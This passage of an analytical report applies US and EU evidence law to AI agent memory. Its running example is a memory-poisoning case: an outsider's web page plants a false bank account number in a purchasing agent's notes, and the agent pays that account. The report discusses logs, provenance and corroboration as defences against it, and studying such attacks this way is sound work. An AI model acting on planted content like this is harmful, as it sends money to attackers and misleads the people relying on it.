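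If the manager typed the false note by hand, only the ordinary low threshold would apply. Judge James Dever, who chairs the parent committee, asked why forgeries made with generative AI should get special treatment. Capra answered that they are easier to make and much harder to detect. His argument is persuasive for video but weak for a six-word note, which anyone can forge perfectly with a keyboard. Furman suggested that the rule might cover every kind of fake. Capra resisted because that would disturb settled law on other evidence, including social media posts.

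An action gate could still use the two steps. The software could treat a mismatch between account 4471 and the account on earlier invoices as a reason for suspicion, and require confirmation only then. Routine payments would go through without interruption. But a first payment to a new supplier would produce no mismatch, so the gate would need a separate rule for first payments.

### Fifteen judges out of 931

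The committee has held the draft back mainly because few courts seem to need it. The Federal Judicial Center, the federal courts' research body, surveyed trial judges and received 931 responses, a 45% response rate. Only 15 respondents (1.6%) had seen an item challenged as a deepfake. Of the judges who hadn't, 82% said they would require some initial showing before considering such a claim, but a narrow majority still wanted the rules amended.

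The survey counts challenges, so it misses fakes that fool everyone. One judge described a defendant who had pleaded guilty to obstruction of justice for fabricating audio or video evidence that got another person indicted. A count of challenged memories would likewise miss planted memories that no one detects.

Legal Theory Blog's *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion* (2026) describes an experiment that bears on how well judges and jurors could authenticate evidence themselves. In it, 1,783 adults, including judges, lawyers and law students, classified 28 images, videos, audio clips and text passages as authentic or AI-generated. Overall, they did modestly worse than chance. They were at chance for images and audio, where they tended to accept fakes, and below chance for video and text, where they tended to reject genuine items. Legal training didn't help, and participants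 were most confident about the kind of item they judged worst.

Classifying items is harder than judging an exhibit at trial, which comes with witnesses and records, so the result doesn't show that courts usually get authenticity wrong. It is still strong evidence against relying on how an item looks. Henry Zhuhao Wang, Gino Cerrone and Justin Sevier, who draw a similar lesson, would require the proponent to prove authenticity once an opponent gives a specific reason to suspect AI. They would also have courts routinely consider where the item came from, who has held it, and findings from technical tools and experts.

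### Draft Rule 707

A separate proposal, Rule 707, concerns evidence that everyone agrees came from AI. If an expert witness relies on a program's output, Rule 702 lets the judge examine whether the method is reliable. A party might avoid that examination by offering the output directly, or through a technician who only ran the program. Rule 707 would apply the same reliability requirements to the output itself.

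The committee voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish the proposed rule, with the Justice Department opposed, according to National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. Of the 59 written comments received by the deadline, three supported the rule as it stood, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it. Many objected that "machine-generated" could cover ordinary data such as phone locations. The ACLU and the New York City Bar Association wanted action because they believed parties were already presenting AI output without experts.

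In May 2026 the committee rewrote the draft to cover "artificial intelligence" only. The new version normally requires an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the output, but in exceptional cases a court could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests. The committee chose not to publish it yet, and in June the parent committee left it for further study alongside the deepfake rule.

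The Justice Department thinks the existing rules are enough. In a letter included in the meeting papers of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), it gives the example of an AI tool that drafts the minutes of a meeting for a person to correct. Courts now tend to admit such records because a person was involved. Under the original draft of the rule, the parties might have to work out which parts the AI wrote, often when it was too late to do so. A memory store that agents and employees both edit would present the same difficulty unless it kept a version history that identified the author of each change.

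According to the note to the revised draft, judges should consider what records a system keeps, what it deletes, and whether anyone can reproduce or audit its output. An agent with memory would do badly on these criteria if its operator saved its answers but not the entries it retrieved.

### The October panels

Outside experts considered both drafts in Boston on 15 October 2026. Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026) reports that panellists had trouble separating "AI-generated" evidence from the ordinary use of software. Shira Anderson, a policy adviser at OpenAI, told the committee that she did not expect a scientific way of detecting AI-made images in the future. According to N+'s *OpenAI y Meta Advierten al Poder Judicial de EUA Sobre el Riesgo*, Devin Norder of Meta added that people cannot tell the output of recent leading models from authentic material, and that such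 output costs almost nothing to make. Furman replied that courts still hadn't seen many cases.

In *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, Lawyers for Civil Justice (LCJ) asked the panels to consider whether the other side can properly test AI evidence at trial with no expert to cross-examine, even if the evidence meets the threshold for admission. The same question applies to a memory entry, which no one cross-examines.

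The committee appears split. *A Deepfake Evidentiary Rule (Just in Case)* explains that its plan since 2025 has been to keep a deepfake rule ready for quick use if problems arise. Even quick adoption would take years. Furman estimated in May that a draft published in the summer of 2026 could not take effect before December 2028, and the committee then accepted another year's delay. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are now "inching toward mothballing" the AI project. The low threshold in Rule 901(a) will therefore likely govern AI memories for several years.

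### Presumptions in the European Union

The EU starts from a different place for some electronic records. Its eIDAS Regulation of 2014 gives special legal effect to "qualified" signatures, seals and timestamps, which depend on providers that national authorities supervise:

- A qualified signature, which belongs to a person, has the same legal effect as a handwritten one.
- A qualified seal, which belongs to a company or other organisation, creates a presumption that the data are intact and came from that organisation.
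- A qualified timestamp creates a presumption that its date and time are accurate and that the data are intact.

The other side can try to rebut these presumptions. In a US court, the firm would begin by producing evidence that its log is authentic. In an EU court, if the log had a qualified timestamp, the insurer would have to show that the date was wrong or that someone had changed the log. An EU court cannot reject an ordinary electronic signature just because it is electronic or not qualified, but the signature would not give the firm a presumption. Signatures made with the keys in a system like MemLineage would normally be of this ordinary kind.

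The EU system favours parties who prepare their evidence in advance, which suits memory logs because software can obtain a timestamp automatically. But the presumption of origin covers only the organisation that applied the seal. If the memory provider seals the supplier note, the court presumes that the note came from the provider, but the firm must still prove what role the web page played.

### The firm's exhibit

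Back in the US court, the firm wants the jury to conclude that an outsider's web page led the agent to pay account 4471. That conclusion rests on five separate claims, and the people who can support them mostly work for someone else:

| Claim | Who can show it | Ordinary proof | What a signed log adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The exhibit matches the store | The technician who copied it | Certificate of matching hashes | Very little |
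| The note existed before the payment | The memory provider | Certified version history | A lot, if an outsider held a copy of the log's root before the payment |
| The agent retrieved the note before paying | The firm, or the model's provider | Retrieval record, or stored model calls | Evidence that nobody changed the retrieval record later |
| The number came from the web page | The firm, or the browser tool's operator | Saved page, browser log | A firm link between note and page, if the software recorded one |
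| An outsider posted the number | The supplier or its web host | Testimony, website access records | Nothing |

The firm, as proponent, has to gather all of this, by subpoena if necessary. The hearsay rules determine whether it could also use the note to prove the truth of its contents.

The memory store would probably reach the jury even without signatures, because a technician's testimony about where the file came from and how the system works would meet the low threshold in Rule 901(a). The signed log therefore matters less for getting the exhibit admitted than for convincing the jury.

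The insurer might argue that anyone could produce such a file with a chatbot. That argument should fail under the reasoning in *Amyda*, because it applies equally to every text file. The insurer would have a serious argument if a former employee swore that a manager added the note after the supplier called. Under present law, the technician's testimony could still be enough to put the exhibit before the jury, which would hear both accounts. Under draft Rule 901(c), if the manager had used a chatbot, the judge would first have to find the note more likely authentic than not, and the technician's testimony might not be enough.

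If the firm holds the signing key and the only copy of the log, the insurer can argue that the manager could have rebuilt the log and signed it again. The firm can rebut this with a root that an outside service recorded before the payment. A root recorded the day after the supplier's call shows only that the note existed by then.

The insurer may also ask about gaps. In the Eighth Circuit's *United States v. Belt*, the trial court admitted home security footage that had missing segments, the longest more than 22 minutes, and did not show the car hitting the victim. In July 2026 the appeals court declined to rehear the case. A judge who disagreed wrote that such gaps need an explanation before a jury sees the recording, and should not merely affect how much weight the jury gives it. That view isn't the law, but the firm should expect the question if its log lacks the minutes around the payment.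 A documented setting that deletes old versions after 30 days is a decent answer, but a hash chain isn't, because it can't reveal an event that the software never logged.

The agent's own explanation of why it paid account 4471 would be the firm's weakest evidence. The agent would be reconstructing its reasons from the same records the jury can read, and its explanation would look like an expert's opinion about how an AI system reached a decision. Draft Rule 707 would probably apply, so the firm would ordinarily need a human expert to defend the explanation. The same goes for a lineage score, such as a second model's estimate that the web page had 90% influence on the note. The firm would do better to put the saved page, the note, the retrieval record and the payment order side by side and let the jury compare the account numbers.

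## Copies, summaries, hearsay and implanted recollection

Authentication doesn't settle what the firm's exhibit can prove. Courts have separate rules for copies, summaries, repeated statements and witnesses' memories. Legal writers have discussed whether AI output counts as hearsay or a business record. The rules on copies and recollection, and the court decisions on hypnosis, don't mention AI, so applying them to an agent's memory is this report's own analogy.

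### Originals, copies and summaries

Under Rule 1002 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, as printed by the U.S. House of Representatives, a party that wants to prove what a document says normally needs the original. Any accurate printout of an electronic record counts as an original. Under Rule 1003, a duplicate is as admissible as the original unless there is a genuine question about the original's authenticity or admitting the copy would be unfair.

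If the firm saved the web page, it can use the saved copy to prove what the page said. The agent's note is a poor substitute because "Supplier is paid at account 4471" is a rewording, and a duplicate has to reproduce the original accurately. The firm could use the note under Rule 1004 if the page no longer existed anywhere, provided the firm hadn't destroyed it in bad faith. A routine deletion setting probably isn't bad faith, but it would be harder to defend if the firm left it running after the supplier's call.

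Rule 1006 is a closer model for memory. It lets a party use a summary to prove the content of records too voluminous to examine conveniently in court. The records themselves must be admissible, so a party can't use a summary to get inadmissible material into evidence. The party must also let the other side examine or copy the records.

The agent's monthly digest of forty invoices resembles such a summary, but the supplier note doesn't, because a single web page isn't voluminous. The rule still suggests a sensible design for memory, in which a system may work from its notes if it keeps the underlying material and lets someone check it.

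Liu and Zhao had three models decide which notes a memory should accept. When the models could see more of the earlier conversation, Gemma's acceptance of sound notes with incomplete citations rose from 58.0% to 95.5%, and Qwen's rose from 82.1% to 93.8%. But the models still accepted 59–89% of unsupported notes. Keeping the sources therefore helped the models accept good notes more than it helped them reject bad ones. In court, the opposing party has a strong reason to look for errors, and a memory system may need a checker with a similar incentive.

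A party can also mislead by quoting selectively. If a message reads "someone said Alice was promoted to admin" and one side introduces only "Alice was promoted to admin", Rule 106 lets the other side insist on including "someone said". An agent has no opponent to do this, so its software would have to keep the qualification attached to the note.

### Hearsay and its layers

Hearsay is a statement that a person made outside the current trial and that a party offers to prove that what it asserts is true. Courts exclude it unless an exception applies. The outsider's web page would be hearsay if someone offered it to prove that account 4471 belonged to the supplier. The firm says the page was false and offers it only to show what the agent read before paying, so neither the page nor the note is hearsay for that purpose.

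Wang and colleagues make a similar distinction for agents, although the parallel with hearsay is this report's own. They keep one view of everything that influenced a run and another of the evidence that supports its claims. The firm needs the first view to explain the payment, while someone checking whether the account is correct needs the second.

When several people pass on a statement, Rule 805 requires a separate ground for admitting each layer. Suppose the supplier's bookkeeper tells an employee that the company now uses account 4471. The employee repeats this in an email, which the agent saves. The email might qualify as a business record, but the bookkeeper's remark would still need its own ground for admission.

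If *gᵢ* is 1 when layer *i* has a ground and 0 when it doesn't, the rule is

admissible = min { g₁, …, gₙ }

This has the same form as the rule that a derived note has no more authority than its least trusted source. Under either rule, a statement doesn't become more trustworthy because a respectable person or tool repeats it. The comparison is this report's own, and it has limits.

Xu and colleagues' firewall values each layer by its type of source, so a web page always ranks below the user's confirmation, whereas courts pay more attention to the circumstances in which a person spoke. Courts may admit a stranger's shout at the sight of a car crash, but usually not a careful account that an honest colleague gave a week later.

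Under the firewall's formula, adding a source can never raise a claim's authority, but Rule 807 allows a court to admit hearsay that no other exception covers if the circumstances and any corroboration make it trustworthy enough. Louck's TMA-NM is closer to Rule 807 because it accepts two independent confirmations.

Rule 807 also requires the statement to be more probative than any other evidence the party could obtain with reasonable effort, and memory designers could copy this condition. The account number on the web page would fail that test because the firm could call the supplier.

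Expert witnesses complicate the layer rule. Rule 703 lets experts base opinions on inadmissible material if others in their field would reasonably rely on it. But according to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, the Supreme Court held in *Smith v. Arizona* that the right to confront witnesses bars a testimonial forensic report offered through an expert who didn't help make it. Many lower courts now read the decision as barring the expert from relying on the report at all, which conflicts with Rule 703. The jury hears the expert, but nobody can question the report's author. A trusted tool that repeats untrusted text creates a similar problem.

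The largest difference concerns the agent's own rewriting. The hearsay rules define a statement as a person's assertion, so a court might not treat the rewriting as a layer of hearsay. Rule 805 would then apply to the bookkeeper's and the employee's statements but not to the agent's rewriting, which is the step most likely to lose the source.

### Whether machine output is hearsay

Courts have traditionally treated machine-generated records, such as laboratory readings and transaction records, as non-hearsay because no person made the statement, according to the law firm Kilpatrick's summary of a May 2026 bar association panel. *Public Comment Proposed Rule 707* (2026), a lawyer's submission to the federal rule-makers, argues more broadly that AI output isn't testimony and doesn't express human opinion. This view fits the text of the rules and has a practical basis, because one purpose of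 the hearsay rule is to get people to testify under cross-examination, and nobody can put a language model under oath.

The opposing argument is that generative AI does more than record events. According to Kilpatrick's summary, it produces human-like assertions, often optimised for plausibility rather than truth. Treating them all as non-hearsay could turn the requirement of a human speaker into a loophole. Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (2026) describes law professor Jeffrey Bellin's similar concern that no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was the perpetrator. Bellin looks to hearsay law for a solution.

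Draft Rule 707 instead treats such output like expert testimony. National Law Review reports that the rule-makers' example was an AI diagnostic report concluding that a doctor had missed a diagnosis.

For agent memory, it helps to separate what a person asserted from what the model added. The outsider asserted that the supplier used account 4471, and that is still a person's statement after a model rewords it. So a party offering the note to prove who owned the account should still need a ground for admitting the outsider's claim.

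The dispute matters more when nobody made the assertion, as when a memory program recorded Sharon Brown's hope of starting an academy as a fact. A hearsay rule for AI could exclude the invented part because there is no person to question. Under the expert rules, a court would assess whether the program draws such inferences reliably, which seems a better test. A court could apply either approach only if the system had kept the conversation, because the note alone doesn't show which part the model added.

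### An agent's notes as business records

Rule 803(6) admits many routine business records even when they are hearsay. The supplier note meets some of its conditions easily:

| Condition | Supplier note |
|---|---|
| Made at or near the time | Yes, soon after the agent read the page |
| Made by someone with knowledge, or from information they passed on | No identified person |
| Kept in the course of a regular activity | Yes |
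| Making such records is a regular practice | Yes, if the agent routinely saves supplier details |
| A custodian, another qualified witness or a certificate shows all this | Possible for the routine, but not for the missing person |
| The opponent doesn't show that the source or method is untrustworthy | Unlikely, because the note omits its source |

According to Kilpatrick's summary, the exception fits poorly when an algorithm makes substantive decisions without a person's knowledge or review. The best counterargument is that the rule also covers information passed on by someone with knowledge. If an employee confirms the account by phone and the agent copies the employee's report word for word, the agent is acting as a typist. The argument is weaker when the agent chooses what to save and rewrites it. The supplier's statement to the employee would still be a separate layer of hearsay.

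A log line such as "14:03, paid €18,400" is easier to admit because it records something the software did. Under Rule 803(7), the firm could also use the absence of an entry in regularly kept records as evidence that it made no other payment to account 4471. The insurer could object that the records are untrustworthy, using Zhao's point that a log written only by the audited party isn't proof of its own completeness.

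The insurer may find it easier to use the notes against the firm. Statements by a party's agents or employees about their work aren't hearsay when the other side offers them. It is unclear whether this covers a software agent, because the rules require the speaker to be a person. The insurer could instead argue that the firm adopted the notes by acting on them.

### An agent as a witness

Software can't testify, but the rules for human witnesses suggest ways to handle an agent's notes. These comparisons are original.

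Rule 602 requires a witness to have personal knowledge. The purchasing agent read a web page but had no personal knowledge of who owned the bank account, so under this rule the agent could report that "the supplier's website listed account 4471", but not that "Supplier is paid at account 4471". A memory program could follow the same rule by saving what the agent observed, and saving the conclusion only after someone has checked it.

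Rule 612 applies when a witness looks at a document to refresh their memory. If the witness uses the document while testifying, the other side can inspect it, question the witness about it and introduce the relevant parts. If the witness read it before testifying, the judge decides whether fairness requires the same access. If someone claims that parts of the document are unrelated, the judge reviews it privately and removes any unrelated parts. If prosecutors in a criminal case don't produce the document as ordered, the judge must strike the testimony or declare a mistrial.

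An agent usually has no other recollection for the note to refresh, but the right to inspect the note is still a good model for agents. Anyone who relies on an agent's answer should be able to see the entries behind it, with unrelated private material removed. ChatGPT's Sources list provides some of this.

Rule 803(5), on recorded recollection, seems a better fit. It covers a record of something the witness once knew but can no longer recall well enough to testify fully and accurately. The witness must have made or adopted the record while the matter was fresh in their memory, and it must accurately reflect what they knew.

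A person can often vouch for an old record by explaining that they took care to write the number down correctly. The agent can't do this, because it keeps nothing from the session except the note. If a copy of the web page were saved too, anyone could check the note against it.

A party that offers such a record can read it to the jury but can't submit it as an exhibit, which reduces the risk that jurors will give it too much weight. HERMES does nearly the opposite when it loads saved memories into the system prompt, where the operator's instructions go.

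### Witnesses who have been under hypnosis

Cases about hypnosis are the closest legal treatment of possibly implanted memories. In June 1978, someone stabbed Jane Sell in her New Jersey bedroom. She didn't identify the attacker, and three weeks later a psychiatrist hypnotised her with two officers and a medical student in the room. A detective asked whether the attacker was David, her husband, and she said no. The detective then asked, "Is it Paul?", meaning her former husband, Paul Hurd, and she said yes. When she later expressed doubts, the detective and the psychiatrist encouraged her to accept the identification. Six days after the session, she named Hurd in a police statement.

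In *State v. Hurd* (1981), the New Jersey Supreme Court excluded the identification but didn't ban all testimony after hypnosis. Justice Pashman reasoned that ordinary memory is also open to suggestion and invention. Hypnosis therefore had to be reasonably likely to produce recall as accurate as ordinary memory, and the party offering the testimony had to prove this by clear and convincing evidence. That party also had to show compliance with six safeguards:

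1. A psychiatrist or psychologist experienced in hypnosis conducts the session.
2. That professional is independent of the prosecution, the investigators and the defence.
3. Anything either side tells the professional beforehand is on record.
4. The witness first describes in detail what they already remember.
5. The professional records every contact with the witness, preferably on video.
6. Nobody else is present.

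The safeguards came from Martin Orne, an expert for the defence. He also warned that without independent verification, nobody can tell whether a particular detail recalled under hypnosis is real or invented.

The New Jersey Supreme Court abandoned this approach in 2006, in *State of New Jersey v. Clarence M. Moore*. The victim of a sexual assault had glimpsed her attacker in a dark room. Before hypnosis, she said that without her contact lenses she saw only a blur beyond a couple of feet. A psychologist then hypnotized her and told her she would remember the face "crystal clear". At trial she was certain the man was Moore. When the lawyers confronted her with her earlier statement about her eyesight, she replied that it had been accurate "before I was hypnotized".

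The court concluded that hypnosis creates false confidence, which makes cross-examination ineffective, and that nobody can measure how reliable the resulting testimony is. It also listed source amnesia, or losing track of where a memory came from. By then, Orne himself had rejected the safeguards because they couldn't stop witnesses from mixing hypnotic memories with ordinary ones. The court counted 26 states that generally excluded such testimony, nine that decided case by case, six that relied on safeguards and four that admitted it and left its weight to the jury.

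The U.S. Supreme Court's *Rock v. Arkansas* (1987) limits these bans. Vickie Rock was on trial for shooting her husband. After hypnosis, she remembered that her finger hadn't been on the trigger and that the gun went off when he grabbed her arm. A firearms expert then found that the gun could fire without anyone pulling the trigger. The trial judge allowed her to repeat only what she had told the psychologist before hypnosis. The Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that a state can't automatically exclude all of a defendant's testimony about memories recalled after hypnosis. The decision is based on the defendant's right to testify and doesn't cover other witnesses.

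### Which safeguards carry over

The comparison between these cases and agents is original to this report, and it is imperfect. A hypnotised witness usually experienced the event, and the hypnotist usually means to help. But the effects the New Jersey court described resemble those of laundering: outside suggestion, invented detail, excessive confidence and a lost source. An agent's opinion of its own note is also weak evidence, because the agent usually has only the text to judge by.

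**A record of the earlier state** works better for software than for people. In *Hurd*, the court found no statement of what Sell had remembered before hypnosis. Even a careful interview would have captured only part of her memory, and nobody could have restored that memory afterward. A memory store can keep an exact snapshot and restore it. Orne's main reason for giving up on safeguards therefore applies less to an agent whose entries stay separate, but it still applies if the system merges old and new claims into one summary and deletes the originals.

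**A record of the session** would include the pages and tool results the agent read, its instructions about what to save, and every write to memory. It needs to cover the whole session. In *Moore*, the psychologist turned off the recorder for two minutes before inducing hypnosis and again during the final minutes.

Even a complete recording may not show what influenced the witness. Pashman noted that an expert watching a video can struggle to identify the cues. Unlike a court dealing with a witness, the firm can at least rerun the agent's session without the web page.

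The rule against having investigators in the room also has a useful counterpart in AI memory systems. A model that summarises the user's wishes with a web page in its context is open to suggestions from that page. The software could instead give the model only the user's messages for that summary and have it summarise outside material in a separate step.

Independent corroboration is the most important of these protections. The woman in *Moore* recognised a tan suede jacket as her attacker's, but she had first described the jacket under hypnosis. The court didn't treat her recognition of it as independent support for her identification. Liu and Zhao apply a similar rule to agents by not counting earlier memories as independent evidence for claims drawn from the same history.

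The examination of the gun in *Rock* was better evidence because its result didn't depend on anyone's memory. Still, it showed that the gun could misfire, not that it had. A call to the supplier about account 4471 would be independent in the same way, but a second website might not be.

Excluding a witness can end a prosecution, as the State conceded it would in *Moore*. Refusing to pay an account that appears only in an uncorroborated note usually requires only a phone call to resolve, so a strict rule is easier to justify for payments than for witnesses. The rule also needn't be a blanket ban like the one the Supreme Court rejected in *Rock*, because the firm can pay as soon as the supplier confirms the account.
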